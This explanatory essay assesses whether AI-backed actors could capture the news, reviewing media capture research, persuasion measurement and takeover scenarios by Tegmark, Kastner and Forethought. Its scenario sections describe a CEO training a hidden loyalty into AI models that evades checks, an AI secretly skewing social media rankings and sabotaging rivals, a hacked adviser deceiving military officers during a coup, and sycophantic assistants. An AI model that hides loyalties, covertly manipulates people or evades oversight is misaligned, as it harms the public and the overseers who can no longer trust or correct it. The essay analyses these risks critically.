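# Could AI-backed actors take over the news? Scenarios and evidence

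## What capturing the news would mean

Epistemic capture ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge") is a state in which one or a few actors can decide what most of a public hears and believes about public affairs, and others can't effectively correct them. Several stories and forecasts describe how a company with advanced AI might bring this about by giving news away, making better news than anyone else, or buying the outlets people already follow, and then steering opinion. The idea is related to the older one of media capture, in which owners, funders or governments control news outlets and use them for their own ends. Media capture has many real cases and has been studied for about twenty years, while epistemic capture by an AI company is still a conjecture.

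### Media capture and epistemic capture

The word "capture" comes from the economics of regulation, where it describes an agency that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to police. Schiffrin (2017) applied the idea to the press in her edited collection, *In the Service of Power*. If newspapers and broadcasters help to regulate a society by exposing abuses, the people they watch have a reason to seek control of them. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) had already presented a formal economic model of how a government without censors can still influence the news through a "cozy" relationship with the media, and which features of the media market allow this. According to Schiffrin, the paper concluded that easier entry and more competing outlets make capture harder. AI makes an outlet cheap to start, which favors competition, but it may also leave a few companies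 controlling how every outlet reaches its readers.

Scholars disagree about how much of a media system must be controlled before the term "media capture" applies. The political scientist Alina Mungiu-Pippidi, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, defines it as control of news media by governments or by "vested interests networked with politics". Dragomir (2026), in *The Architecture of Media Capture*, uses a stricter definition, in which most or all news institutions work as part of a cartel of government and business. The University of Perugia's *What's media capture?* adopts the concept but calls it "dubious and slippery". The broader definition, which can apply to a single newspaper, is more useful for AI because an AI company may have no government backing.

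A country can have extensive media capture without epistemic capture, as Russia did in the 1990s by Dragomir's account. Media barons such as Vladimir Gusinsky and Boris Berezovsky used their television channels as political weapons against each other, and no single version of events won out. After Vladimir Putin came to power in 2000, the Kremlin brought the main channels under its control within about two years. A few independent outlets, including the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta*, kept publishing until 2022, but their audiences were too small to threaten the official line. The words "without effective correction" are an important part of the definition because correction was available in Russia for two decades, but most people never saw it.

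The term "epistemic capture" has no settled meaning. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, uses "epistemic capture or lock-in" for a feedback loop that can arise without anyone trying to take control. He imagines a region without newspapers where an AI outlet starts to cover town meetings reliably. Residents adjust their views and priorities to its coverage, the system learns from those residents, and eventually nobody can tell what the community would have cared about on its own. You On AI Encyclopedia's *Epistemic Capture* applies the term to interest groups that shape the categories and measures through which people understand a policy area. It is an undated web entry and weak evidence, except that the term is used loosely. Saltelli, Dankel and colleagues (2021), in *Science, the endless frontier of regulatory capture*, describe something similar under another name,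 an "epistemic ladder" that lobbyists climb from disputing the evidence to discrediting the idea of regulation.

Other writers describe the deliberate, concentrated version under different names. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that only a few actors can build the most advanced systems, that they could use them to spread their preferred narratives, and that a small part of society would then control what most people hear. This is very close to the definition at the top, though the paper doesn't use the term. Regilme, in *The digital oligarchic public sphere*, writes of "epistemic monopolization" by technology billionaires. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of problems, most of which could arise without anyone intending them: persuasion and manipulation, people handing their thinking over to machines, and feedback loops between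 humans and AI.

### The chain that every capture story needs

Whoever the captor is, six things have to happen.

1. The captor reaches an audience. An article that nobody opens changes nobody's mind, however persuasive it is.
2. The audience comes to depend on the source. Readers who follow five outlets can notice when one of them leaves something out. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes a shift that bears on this: a search engine returned a ranked list of competing pages, while a chatbot returns one synthesised answer, and the work of comparing sources drops away. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) likewise expects people to rely on AI as a "critical intermediary" and not merely a tool.
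3. The source earns trust. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, in a chapter of Schiffrin's collection, points out that readers who know an owner's interests can discount what the owner's paper prints. He adds that many readers don't know.
4. The captor controls the content. It has to get its slant (a consistent lean in which stories appear and how they are told, even when each statement is true) past the journalists, or past whoever trains and tests the AI model. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, argue that AI companies already reshape what people see through decisions that the public has no view of.
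5. The content changes beliefs. People may read a slanted outlet for years because it agrees with them, in which case it has nothing to change.
6. Changed beliefs turn into power, through votes, laws, contracts or appointments, before anybody organises against it.

An attempt to capture the news fails if any link in the chain breaks. An outlet with a vast, trusting audience is no danger if its editors ignore the owner, and perfect control over what a paper prints achieves nothing if its readers have stopped taking it seriously. Each additional link also lowers the chance of success. If each of the six links had a 70 percent chance of holding, an invented figure that assumes the earlier links held, the whole chain would hold about 12 percent of the time (0.7 to the sixth power). At 90 percent each, it would hold about 53 percent of the time.

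Multiplying the chances this way can mislead, though, because the steps may not be independent. A product good enough to reach everybody will probably earn some trust along the way, so the later chances may be higher than they look when taken one at a time. An attempt that fails at a late step can still do harm. An actor who shifts a close election by a single point may change who governs, even though that is far short of deciding what the public believes.

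### Three routes

The quickest way to reach people is to give them something they want for free. This could be news, or a chatbot or video service that happens to carry news. If rivals lose enough readers or income to it, dependence on it may follow. A product can cause this loss, called displacement, without being a news outlet. For example, an AI search summary (an AI-written answer shown above or instead of links to its sources) can cut a newspaper's referral traffic, the visits that reach its site through links on other services. Offering a product for free does not obviously make people trust it.

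A patient captor could build trust directly by publishing accurate and balanced reporting for years and only then introducing slant, as in the physicist Max Tegmark's fictional Omega story. This approach is slow. It is also awkward for the captor, because the outlet provides a real public service during the honest years and then risks its reputation as soon as anyone can see the slant.

The buyer of an existing outlet gets its readers, their habits and their trust in one purchase, and can go straight to controlling the content. The drawbacks are the price, the publicity, and that staff and readers are free to leave. In the takeovers Dragomir describes, the buyer accepts financial losses because regulatory favours, state contracts or legal protection more than make up for them. He sees a new variant forming in the United States, where the buyers are technology billionaires whose main business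 is AI, cloud computing and data. *Media Capture*, which the campaign group MediaJustice openly presents as an organising tool, groups much the same American events under ownership, financial dependency and control of platforms.

Any of these routes could produce an AI-backed outlet, meaning one whose content, funding or strategy depends on an AI developer or on AI systems its owner controls. Someone trying to capture the news could also combine routes.

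### Who pays for news

News outlets get their money from subscriptions, advertising, public funding and owners' subsidies, in proportions that vary by country and outlet. Each source gives someone influence over the outlet. Stiglitz observes that the financial press can come to reflect the financial sector's views partly because that sector supplies both its advertisers and its subscribers. Governments can gain similar influence through state advertising. Dragomir points out that officials don't need to threaten anyone, because editors can see which other papers have lost that advertising.

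Owners' subsidies matter most for the capture scenarios. The media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, also writing in Schiffrin's collection, gives three reasons to own an outlet (power, public service and profit) and expects power to matter more as profits shrink. The American billionaire Sheldon Adelson probably didn't own his free Israeli daily, *Israel Hayom*, for profit, since it lost $190 million in seven years, according to a *Haaretz* headline that Dragomir cites.

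Technology companies have recently put money into news as well. Dragomir counts more than 450 newsrooms with Google funding and cites a $250 million deal under which the publisher News Corp licenses its journalism to OpenAI. He regards this as a conflict of interest, since the same newsrooms report on the AI industry. He expects softer coverage mainly by analogy with newspapers that once depended on drug advertising, so his suspicion is reasonable but not yet established.

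Costs matter as much as income. Nearly all the expense of news goes into producing the first copy. An investigation that takes a reporter three months costs the same whether a thousand people read it or ten million. In print, each additional reader also required paper, ink and delivery, but online, one more reader costs only a small fraction of a cent in computing and bandwidth. A chatbot's answer costs more than a stored page because a computer has to generate it each time, but it is still cheap. A newsroom with a budget of $50 million a year would spend $50 per reader if it had one million readers, and $1 per reader if it had fifty million.

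A company with profits elsewhere can therefore pay the $50 million itself, charge nothing, and grow without its losses growing much. Economists call this cross-subsidy. Charging nothing would give the company no advantage over the large amount of online news that is already free. Its advantage would have to come from a newsroom that is much larger than rivals can afford, or one that uses AI to do the same work for far less money.

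### How researchers measure persuasion

If an outlet's readers vote differently from everyone else, that is almost no evidence of the outlet's influence, because people choose outlets that suit them. The standard way to measure influence is to randomly assign people to either get a message (the treatment group) or not (the control group). With enough people, the two groups will be similar in everything else, so a later difference between them, beyond sampling error, is due to the message. Where researchers can't run such an experiment, they look for situations that happen to resemble one, such as a cable channel reaching some towns before others for reasons unrelated to politics.

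The simplest measure is the percentage-point effect, the difference between the treatment and control groups in an outcome measured on a 0–100 scale or as a share of people. If 48 percent of the treatment group votes for a party and 46 percent of the control group does, the effect is 2 percentage points.

Two points may be a lot or a little. Perhaps only half of the treatment group ever saw the message, and 46 percent of voters were on the party's side to begin with and couldn't be won over. The persuasion rate adjusts for both. It is the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whose behaviour it changes. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence, use this formula:

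f = [(yT − yC) / (eT − eC)] × 1 / (1 − y0)

- f is the persuasion rate (multiply by 100 for a percentage).
- yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do the thing in question, such as voting for the party.
- eT and eC are the shares of the two groups that the message reached.
- y0 is the share that would have done it with no message at all.

In the invented election, exposure is 50 percent in the treatment group and zero in the control group. Dividing the 2-point effect (0.02) by 0.50 gives 0.04, and dividing that by 0.54, the share not already convinced, gives about 0.074, so f is about 7.4 percent. Counting people gives the same result. Of 100 people in the treatment group, 50 saw the message, 27 of those 50 would not have voted for the party without it, and 2 of those 27 switched.

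Researchers often can't observe y0, so they use yC instead. This is exact if no one in the control group saw the message and slightly off otherwise. If a tenth of the control group had seen it, y0 would be 45.5 percent and f would rise to about 9.2 percent, because the same 2-point difference would come from a smaller gap in exposure.

The formula can be rearranged to give a message's total effect on a population, which is what matters for capture. That effect is the message's reach, times the persuasion rate, times the share of people still open to persuasion, so even a high persuasion rate changes very little if the audience is small. At a rate of 7.4 percent, an outlet that reaches half the voters in the invented election moves the result by 2 points, and one that reaches a twentieth of them moves it by 0.2 points.

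DellaVigna and Gentzkow report an experiment from the 1920s in which a reminder card raised voter registration from 33 to 42 percent, a persuasion rate of 13.4 percent. In a 1998 election in New Haven, the persuasion rate for turnout was 15.6 percent for door-to-door canvassing and 1.0 percent for mailed cards with the same content. These rates measure changes in registration and turnout, not in opinion, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow caution that the high turnout rates come from local elections, where voters are probably less committed. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual measure often overstates the true causal rate, which is the chance that a message moves someone who would not otherwise have acted.

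Many experiments measure attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of recording a yes-or-no act, so the persuasion rate doesn't apply to them directly. An average shift of 4 points could mean that everyone moved 4 points, or that one person in ten moved 40 and the rest didn't move. Only people near the middle of the scale are likely to vote differently as a result, and the average doesn't show how many people were near the middle.

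## The case that an AI-backed company could take over the news

The case for expecting epistemic capture starts from three ordinary-sounding claims about news: good reporting is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, audiences go where the product is better, and people come to believe a source that keeps being right. A company whose AI did most intellectual work better and more cheaply than people could outspend every newsroom, give its reporting away, and be right more often than its rivals for years. By the time it began to steer opinion, its audience would have good reasons to trust it.

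Max Tegmark gives the fullest version of this argument in the Omega story from his book *Life 3.0* (2017), excerpted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). He means it as a thought experiment, attaches no probability to it, and ends by asking readers whether anything remotely like it could happen and whether they would want it to. *EPIC 2014*, a 2004 film by Robin Sloan and Matt Thompson, is also an imagined history. Two works from 2025 make claims about the real future. One is a scenario about the head of an AI company, and its publisher gives a rough probability for the outcome. The other is a research report on AI-enabled coups, which calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no figure.

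### The Omega story

The Omega Team is a secretive group inside a technology company. It builds an AI, Prometheus, that is very good at designing better versions of itself, and keeps it offline so that it can't escape. The team first earns money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs such as transcribing audio. The team earns more than two dollars in fees for every dollar it spends on cloud computing, up to about $1 million a day, beyond which it would attract attention.

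The Omegas then look for something bigger to sell. They reject computer games because a game needs full use of the buyer's computer and could carry code that lets Prometheus escape. They start a media company instead, partly because films and text carry no such risk and partly because they already intend to use the company to gain political power.

They begin with animated series, which don't raise questions about who the actors are. The first episode of each series is free and the rest cost 49 cents each. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and passes $100 million a day after three months. At $100 million a day, they would take in about $36.5 billion a year from programmes that cost almost nothing to make. A news service with a budget of $1 billion a year would use less than 3 percent of that.

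The news channels follow within a year. They are free, carry no advertising and lose money by design, a cross-subsidy like *Israel Hayom*'s but vastly larger. High salaries attract the best investigative reporters, who expose scandals, often local ones, that other outlets miss. The company also pays anyone who sends in something newsworthy. Many of the scoops that the channels credit to citizen journalists actually come from Prometheus, which monitors the internet in real time.

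In countries where viewers are used to partisan news, the Omegas launch a separate channel for each faction. A single centrist channel would first have to persuade partisans to give up their loyalties, whereas these channels only have to persuade them to leave their old broadcaster. Because the channels appear to have different owners, viewers who distrust the other side's channel have no reason to suspect their own.

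The team also uses proxies to buy the most influential existing channels, then removes the advertising and gradually adds its own material. By contrast, OpenAI was publicly known as the buyer of the technology talk show TBPN. In countries with censorship, the channels at first do what the government asks, under the private slogan "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth". Prometheus advises on which politicians to flatter, expose or bribe.

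Rival executives can't see how to make a profit against a better-funded competitor that gives its product away. As their audiences shrink, more of them sell their news channels, usually to a consortium that later turns out to belong to the Omegas. The free service and the purchases would reinforce each other, because networks become cheaper to buy as they lose viewers.

About two years after Prometheus first ran, the Omega channels are the most trusted in the world, and the team moves from building trust to persuasion. Sharp observers have already noticed a slight pull toward the political center. Now the channels slant their coverage through their choice of subjects. They run touching stories about old enemies and investigations into who profits from conflict. Feature films show nuclear war and its aftermath. Scientists who favor disarmament get plenty of airtime to discuss new studies funded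 by organisations that received large donations from new technology companies.

The most original technique comes from the company's education business, which offers courses fitted to each learner. The Omegas use it to build "persuasion sequences", chains of videos that each shift the viewer's opinion and make them want to watch another on a related subject. To calm a dispute between two countries, they release separate documentaries in both that give a more nuanced account of its origins, while likable characters from the other country start to appear in popular entertainment. In terms of the persuasion formula, each video is supposed to change minds and increase the next one's reach, whereas ordinary propaganda has to find its audience again each time.

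Support grows for a program of seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to government social services, cuts to military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Its hidden purpose is to weaken every existing center of power, above all the state. Parties that adopt it win landslides in country after country, with candidates Prometheus has picked and groomed. An alliance of Omega-backed companies takes over the work of governments and ends up running the world.

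The news channels don't achieve all this alone. By the time of the elections, companies that the Omegas secretly control have produced a technological boom, given jobs on community projects to many of the people it put out of work, and donated generously to local politicians. Most voters tell pollsters that their lives are getting better. Tegmark writes that the poorest half of humanity had been earning about 4 percent of the world's income, so the companies could win its votes by sharing a modest part of their profits. The Omegas orchestrate coups and uprisings that topple the few rulers who hold out. Even within the fiction, we can't tell how many votes the news won and how many came from jobs, clinics and schools.

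### What would have to be true

The story's plausibility depends most on **a large and exclusive lead in AI**. Nobody else has anything close to Prometheus for years. Tegmark bases this on the British mathematician Irving Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". If a competitor built a similar system six months later, it could make equally good films at the same tiny cost, prices would fall, and the fortune that pays for the free news would shrink or disappear.

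Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, lists several reasons to expect such a lead. Training the best models may become too expensive for all but the largest projects. The first project to automate AI research could pull far ahead of the others, and it might then extend its lead by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them. A government could also merge the leading projects into one for security reasons.

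**Secrecy** has to cover the AI, the ownership and the purpose. The Omegas invent film suppliers in places such as Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk, where they expect few journalists to visit, and hire real screenwriters who know nothing about Prometheus. Because they use a web of subcontractors, most employees assume that somebody else does the work. When outsiders speculate that the company has powerful AI, a disinformation campaign counters most of the speculation. But the company also employs the best-paid investigative reporters in the world, and for years none of them exposes their own employer. A defender of the story would probably have to say that Prometheus anticipates and blocks every such inquiry, which makes the secrecy depend on the lead in AI.

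**Near-zero production costs** apply only to the entertainment. The news is extremely expensive because it relies on well-paid human reporters. The story therefore requires AI to make another product cheap, and customers to keep paying for that product long after its cost has collapsed. This, too, depends mostly on the absence of competitors.

The scenario also works only if **audiences switch to better channels**, which requires them to notice the difference and care about it. Giving each faction its own channel makes switching easier, because nobody has to change sides first. But the scenario still assumes that large numbers of people want careful local reporting from the news, when many might prefer companionship, outrage or sport.

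Finally, **audiences have to keep trusting the company's channels when their editorial line changes**. In the story, commentators point out the campaign against nuclear weapons and the pull toward the political center, yet the audience stays. Tegmark makes this as easy as possible. The change is gradual, the channels for opposing factions moderate their positions at the same time, most of the better-funded alternatives have been sold, and the message is mainly peace during a period of rising prosperity. Promoting a war, or a tax exemption for the company itself, would strain that trust far more, and Tegmark doesn't consider that case.

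The scenario also assumes that Prometheus does what the Omegas want, an assumption that has little to do with news. The Omegas take elaborate precautions because they aren't sure it will.

Most of these premises would fail without the exclusive lead. If one company really were years ahead, cheap entertainment, lasting profits and perhaps even secrecy would all become much more likely. Audience behaviour is the exception, because an AI lead can improve a news channel but can't guarantee that people want better news or will forgive a trusted source for pushing an agenda.

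### EPIC 2014, or displacement without a plot

A company could displace the press without secrecy or a political aim. Sloan and Thompson imagined this in a film thirteen years before Tegmark's book. The film is presented as an exhibit from a museum of media history, looking back from 2014. In *Grokking Googlezon*, Holovaty (2004) traces the film to a talk the two gave earlier that year at a workshop of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school.

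In the film, Google and Amazon merge into "Googlezon". Its computers extract facts from published articles and recombine them into a story for each reader. The New York Times sues for breach of copyright and loses. Googlezon then launches EPIC, the Evolving Personalized Information Construct, and by 2014 the Times has gone offline, according to Search Engine Roundtable's plot summary, *EPIC 2014*. *The Museum of (future) Media History (1984-2014)* (2005) reproduces the narration, which describes a world where there is more information than ever, everyone contributes to it, and the press "has ceased to exist".

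Googlezon needs far less than the Omegas do. It mainly needs a service that readers find convenient and a court ruling that lets it reuse journalism without permission. It takes its facts from other people's articles and from its own users, so it doesn't have to pay a large staff of reporters. It also doesn't have to spend two years building trust or hide its ownership. The Omegas don't need the court ruling because they pay for original reporting, whereas Googlezon undermines the newspapers whose work it started from.

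The film therefore describes displacement and dependence without epistemic capture. Googlezon's software gives each reader whatever suits them, and nobody at the company decides what the public should believe about public affairs. The loss of a common press is a side effect. Deliberate capture could still follow, since a later owner with political ambitions would find the audience already in place and most of the old competition gone.

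The film's predictions for 2014 were partly right. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to the Future with EPIC* (2014) credited Sloan and Thompson with foreseeing both the benefits and the dangers of personalised news before Facebook, Twitter and smartphones were part of daily life. It also pointed out that Google and Amazon had become fierce competitors instead of merging. This error matters because the merger puts the film's whole system into one company's hands.

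### The AI company CEO

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is the version closest to a forecast, though it involves no news company. It describes a chief executive who gains control of the United States partly by having AI adjust what people see online. Kastner wrote it with the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and used that scenario's timeline.

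Members of the group put the chance that a CEO uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming AI systems don't take over for themselves. The range covers every way a CEO might do it, including military ones. Kastner calls his story one of a few he considers about equally likely, so its chance must be lower than the group's figure for the outcome. Nobody in the group has separately estimated the chance of a takeover through the media.

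Kastner states his assumptions openly:

- Developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend.
- Checking what goals an AI actually has remains harder, so nobody catches the plot.
- One company and one country hold a commanding lead.
- The company's CEO wants power and takes the opportunity.

The story opens in July 2027 at a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose CEO fears that the government is about to push him aside. He has private access to an AI that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. In August he orders it to train a hidden loyalty to him into the company's next models. These models appear to follow the company's official rules, and each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor. In early 2028 the government merges the other American AI projects into OpenBrain's, and the CEO's former competitors lose their independent systems.

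By late 2028 in the scenario, OpenBrain's AI, Agent-5, either runs the ranking algorithms of most social media sites or writes the code for them. It gives favorable stories about the CEO a little more reach and unfavorable ones a little less. It also advises almost everyone with ambitions and writes their speeches and posts, but it does this better for the CEO and his allies and quietly sabotages his rivals at important moments. A politician close to the CEO wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser. The CEO then replaces the other advisers one at a time with his own people until the president is a figurehead.

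This CEO doesn't have to found a channel, pay reporters or persuade anyone to trust a new outlet. Newspapers and broadcasters carry on as before, and Agent-5 influences which of their stories spread. His plan skips the slowest and most expensive parts of the Omega plan, but unlike the Omega plan, it requires other companies to let an AI run their platforms when they can't check its loyalties.

Kastner sees weak points in his own story. If nobody can inspect an AI's goals, the CEO can't tell a loyal AI from one that is using him and plans to betray him later. Kastner also thinks a government that took the danger seriously could prevent this kind of takeover, and more easily than it could prevent AI systems from developing goals of their own.

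### How much power manipulated media can shift

When Kastner posted *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on the forum LessWrong, readers questioned the step from media manipulation to political power. One commenter doubted that slightly biased media and slight sabotage of opponents could change the odds of a CEO becoming dictator "by more than a Bayes factor of 10". A Bayes factor of 10 multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10, so it would raise a 1 in 1,000 chance to about 1 in 100. That increase is alarming, but the CEO would still be very likely to fail.

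The commenter compared Agent-5 with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. TikTok could have altered its recommendations a few years ago, the commenter argued, but it probably could never have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate into power. A large shift would have been obvious to the people it hurt. An AI that pushed harder would need an enormous cover-up, and its plan would no longer be subtle.

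The effect of the same factor of 10 depends heavily on the starting odds. A candidate with an even chance of winning an election would go to about 91 percent. Small nudges might therefore decide a close presidential race, as they seem to in Kastner's story, but fall far short of making an unpopular executive the ruler of a country. The objection is strongest against the later steps, in which the CEO uses one friendly president to gain permanent personal control.

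Kastner replied that readers should picture Agent-5 acting all over the internet at once, nudging particular people in ways that fit their emotional triggers. He argued that social media and disinformation already shape many people's opinions, and that a deliberate, personalised campaign run by a superintelligence could be much more potent. Another commenter compared Agent-5 to an army. One humanoid robot would need to be absurdly good at fighting to defeat the American military in a land battle, but a million robots might need only expert skill. By the same reasoning, millions of coordinated copies of an AI might need no more political skill than the best human operators have. Kastner added that the CEO in his scenario starts out rich and prestigious and might have risen some way through luck and talent alone.

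Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about Agent-5's abilities. The sceptic had thought that it was only moderately better than people at politics, until another reader pointed out that *AI 2027* rates it as "wildly superhuman". The sceptic accepted that the manipulation would have a better than even chance of working with abilities at that level. The remaining dispute was over whether an AI with roughly the skill of a top political operator could do it, a question that matters more for the near future.

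A different objection applies even if the AI is very capable. A commenter noted that quite a bit of research exists on nudging large categories of people, but said they knew of no evidence that an AI could get particular individuals to do particular things. Kastner's plot requires both, because millions of voters have to warm to the CEO, and a president has to appoint him and then accept, one after another, the advisers he chooses.

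Nobody in the exchange cited measurements of how much biased ranking had changed real votes. They argued from analogies with TikTok and robot armies, and the sceptic called their own view a low-confidence guess. Kastner said an earlier draft ended in a military coup, but he changed it because an AI that could defeat the army could probably do something less heavy-handed. The story uses persuasion because he thinks a very powerful AI would prefer it, which is a weaker reason than evidence that it works.

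### Propaganda in *AI-Enabled Coups*

Kastner drew heavily on Forethought's report, which is mostly about force, such as robot soldiers loyal to one person, hacked weapons and secretly built armies. Propaganda is secondary in the report, which lists persuasion as a dangerous capability alongside weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. It attributes the danger to a few people having far better AI than everyone else, and the likely users of propaganda include presidents and generals as well as company executives.

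In one of the report's illustrative scenarios, an elected head of state brings all advanced AI development under a new government agency and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins landslides through "perfectly calibrated messaging and targeted influence campaigns". He also uses AI for surveillance, prosecutes selected opponents, and stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency powers. Eventually he has so much public support, and the remaining checks are so weak, that he can dissolve the legislature. As in Tegmark's Omega story, persuasion is one tool among several, but here the state's legal powers and police fill much of the role that jobs and community projects play in that story.

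The report's most distinctive point about propaganda is that a coup plotter may need to convince only the military officers who could intervene, and only for a few hours. Coups often succeed because people think they already have, so resistance looks pointless. In another of the report's scenarios, most of a country's officers have come to rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it so that it tells all these officers at once that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded, and nobody opposes the coup in time.

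That version avoids most of the delays in the Omega plan, because the officers already use and trust the adviser, and it doesn't matter if they discover the deception the following week. A country with a varied and healthy press might still be vulnerable if everyone in one critical institution took advice from a single system, even though this falls short of epistemic capture of a whole public.

Forethought is much less sure that AI could win over voters than its scenario might suggest. In an appendix to its report, it treats AI-driven landslides for whoever controls the technology as plausible, but adds that "it's not clear how much of an advantage AI will have over humans" in campaigning, political judgment and strategy. It recommends making these abilities public wherever possible, because it considers them dangerous mainly when only one side has them. If every party and newsroom had equally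 good AI, each could answer a rival's well-targeted message with an equally good one.

The report also recommends that AI developers publish the rules their models follow, and that the rules require the models to be truthful and forbid them from subtly influencing people without their knowledge. A company that followed these rules would have trouble using its AI to produce Tegmark's persuasion sequences. Kastner's CEO gets around such a rule by training the AI to have a hidden loyalty that overrides it. This is why Forethought also wants independent auditors to have access to the models, their training data and their training code.

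## The case that control could concentrate without a secret plan

Tegmark's Omegas and Kastner's CEO both depend on a plan they must hide for years. Other writers argue that influence over what people believe could become concentrated, or errors much harder to correct, without a secret plan. People would adopt AI tools because they are useful, and companies would train and sell them in whatever way is most profitable. In some of these scenarios, powerful people do seek influence, but through publicly reported purchases and contracts.

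### Persuasion tools and ideologies

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) gives six examples of such tools. "Analyzers" extend the focus groups and message testing that political campaigns already use. "Feeders" are the recommendation systems and search engines that choose what a person reads. A chatbot could learn from millions of conversations how to argue for a given conclusion, and a "coach" would tell a human persuader what to say next. The last two, which are more exotic, are drugs that make people suggestible and inputs built to make an AI system switch sides. Kokotajlo doesn't expect such inputs to work on humans.

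Feeders have the most to do with news, and Kokotajlo suspects that selective reporting is a much bigger problem than fake stories. A commenter on his post added that someone who researches a subject through a search engine may see only material likely to push them one way, and will hold the resulting opinion more firmly because they think they worked it out themselves.

Kokotajlo's main argument is about ideologies, a word he uses broadly. He expects ideological groups to use persuasion tools on outsiders, and also on their own members to protect them against rival ideas. He wrote in the comments that many people would probably choose to use the tools on themselves, to become more faithful to what they already believe. If every group had equally good tools, the balance between groups might not change. But he thought the tools would be unevenly distributed, that bigger groups would have more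 money and data to improve them, and that central control would discourage members from splitting off. He thought the likely result was a world with fewer and more powerful ideologies.

He expected the tools to improve slowly and people's defences to improve too, leaving "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". He labelled the post speculation, said he hadn't ruled out something more extreme, and gave a 5 percent chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Even a small decline worried him, because a society that gets worse at noticing problems will also be worse at noticing the ones AI creates.

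One commenter objected that the number of ideologies might stay about the same while each became "stickier", meaning harder for its members to leave. Reasonable debate would still suffer, and people on different sides would have fewer trusted sources in common. The commenter compared this to the Covid pandemic, when distrust of public health advice contributed to people refusing masks and vaccines. Kokotajlo called it a good point and said he had perhaps been wrong to emphasise the change in the number of ideologies.

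A country divided among a dozen ideologies that were hard to leave would be bad at correcting its errors, but no single actor would decide what most people believed. Epistemic capture of the whole country would also be difficult, since anyone attempting it would have to win people away from groups already using the same tools to keep them.

In another exchange, a commenter argued that people trying to spread an arbitrary goal would have a big disadvantage against those spreading values that humans already find attractive. Kokotajlo agreed. If they are right, persuasion tools would help a movement with a popular message more than a company with an unpopular one.

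### Assistants that people come to rely on

A company could also build a persuasive AI without meaning to. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, Beth Barnes (2021) points out that developers can easily ask people whether an answer convinced them, but may need an expert to find out whether it was correct. She calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, which would provide a lot of data on what people find convincing. A developer that trains mainly on customer approval will tend to get an assistant that tells people what they want to hear. In the future Barnes considers most typical, assistants learn to give strong arguments for the user's existing position and weak versions of the opposing arguments.

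Barnes describes how such an assistant could come to control somebody's news. At first it is reliable about everyday matters, where the user can check its answers. The user then begins to trust it on questions they can't check, and eventually lets it filter most of what they read, including through personalised news summaries. By then it is hard for them to switch to another product. The Omegas build that kind of trust deliberately, while in Barnes's version it is a by-product of a useful service, and the slant may be there from the start because customers like it.

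Barnes gave a 30 percent chance that an assistant like this would become technically possible early enough to matter, by which she meant at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave the same figure for an AI companion with about as much influence on someone's opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner. She gave 15 percent for an AI that could win people's trust over all other sources, even after a warning that it might be lying. She called these "very made-up numbers", and they cover only whether the technology could exist in time, not whether anyone would use it to capture the news.

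The order of events matters in her argument. She thinks there is probably a "point of no return", after which the people who control widespread persuasive systems could also take over any effort to certify which AI is truthful. But if people adopt truthful assistants first, those assistants could filter out manipulation. Dependence on AI, which makes her worst case possible, would then protect people as long as their assistant is a good one.

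Barnes had serious doubts about this risk, which she thought was perhaps ten times smaller than the standard one of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Humans have presumably evolved some resistance to manipulation by strangers, and political persuasion seemed to have small effects. She also thought that most past alarms about declining public knowledge had been mistaken. Kokotajlo's impression was that collective reasoning had got worse over the previous decade or so, but neither of them had a direct measurement of it. Barnes still took the risk seriously because an assistant or companion might get hours with a person every week, while a campaign gets a few minutes with a voter. She therefore thought its influence was better compared to a spouse's than to an advertisement's.

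A commenter on her post thought she had focused too much on exotic technology, and proposed a scenario in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubles the effect of slanted media. Purely for illustration, the commenter supposed that in 2020 each weekly hour of slanted content had moved a person 2 percentile points along the political spectrum. If the effect simply added up, someone who watched five hours a week would have moved 10 points then, and would move 20 with the new tools. This scenario doesn't require charming chatbots, but both totals depend on the invented 2-point figure.

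### A culture that depends less on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that people could lose influence over their culture even if no human or AI were trying to take it from them. The paper treats ideas, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant has needed people to adopt it and pass it on. Useful variants often spread because they helped the communities that adopted them, and very harmful ones tended to disappear when the communities that held them failed. This protected people poorly, as the history of destructive ideologies shows, but it did limit the damage.

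AI weakens that limit because it can write, recommend and increasingly consume cultural material. An idea might then spread because AI systems can easily process it and pass it on, whether or not it does people any good. AI could also test new variants much faster than people can learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this speed with the decades societies needed to become wary of spam and online radicalisation.

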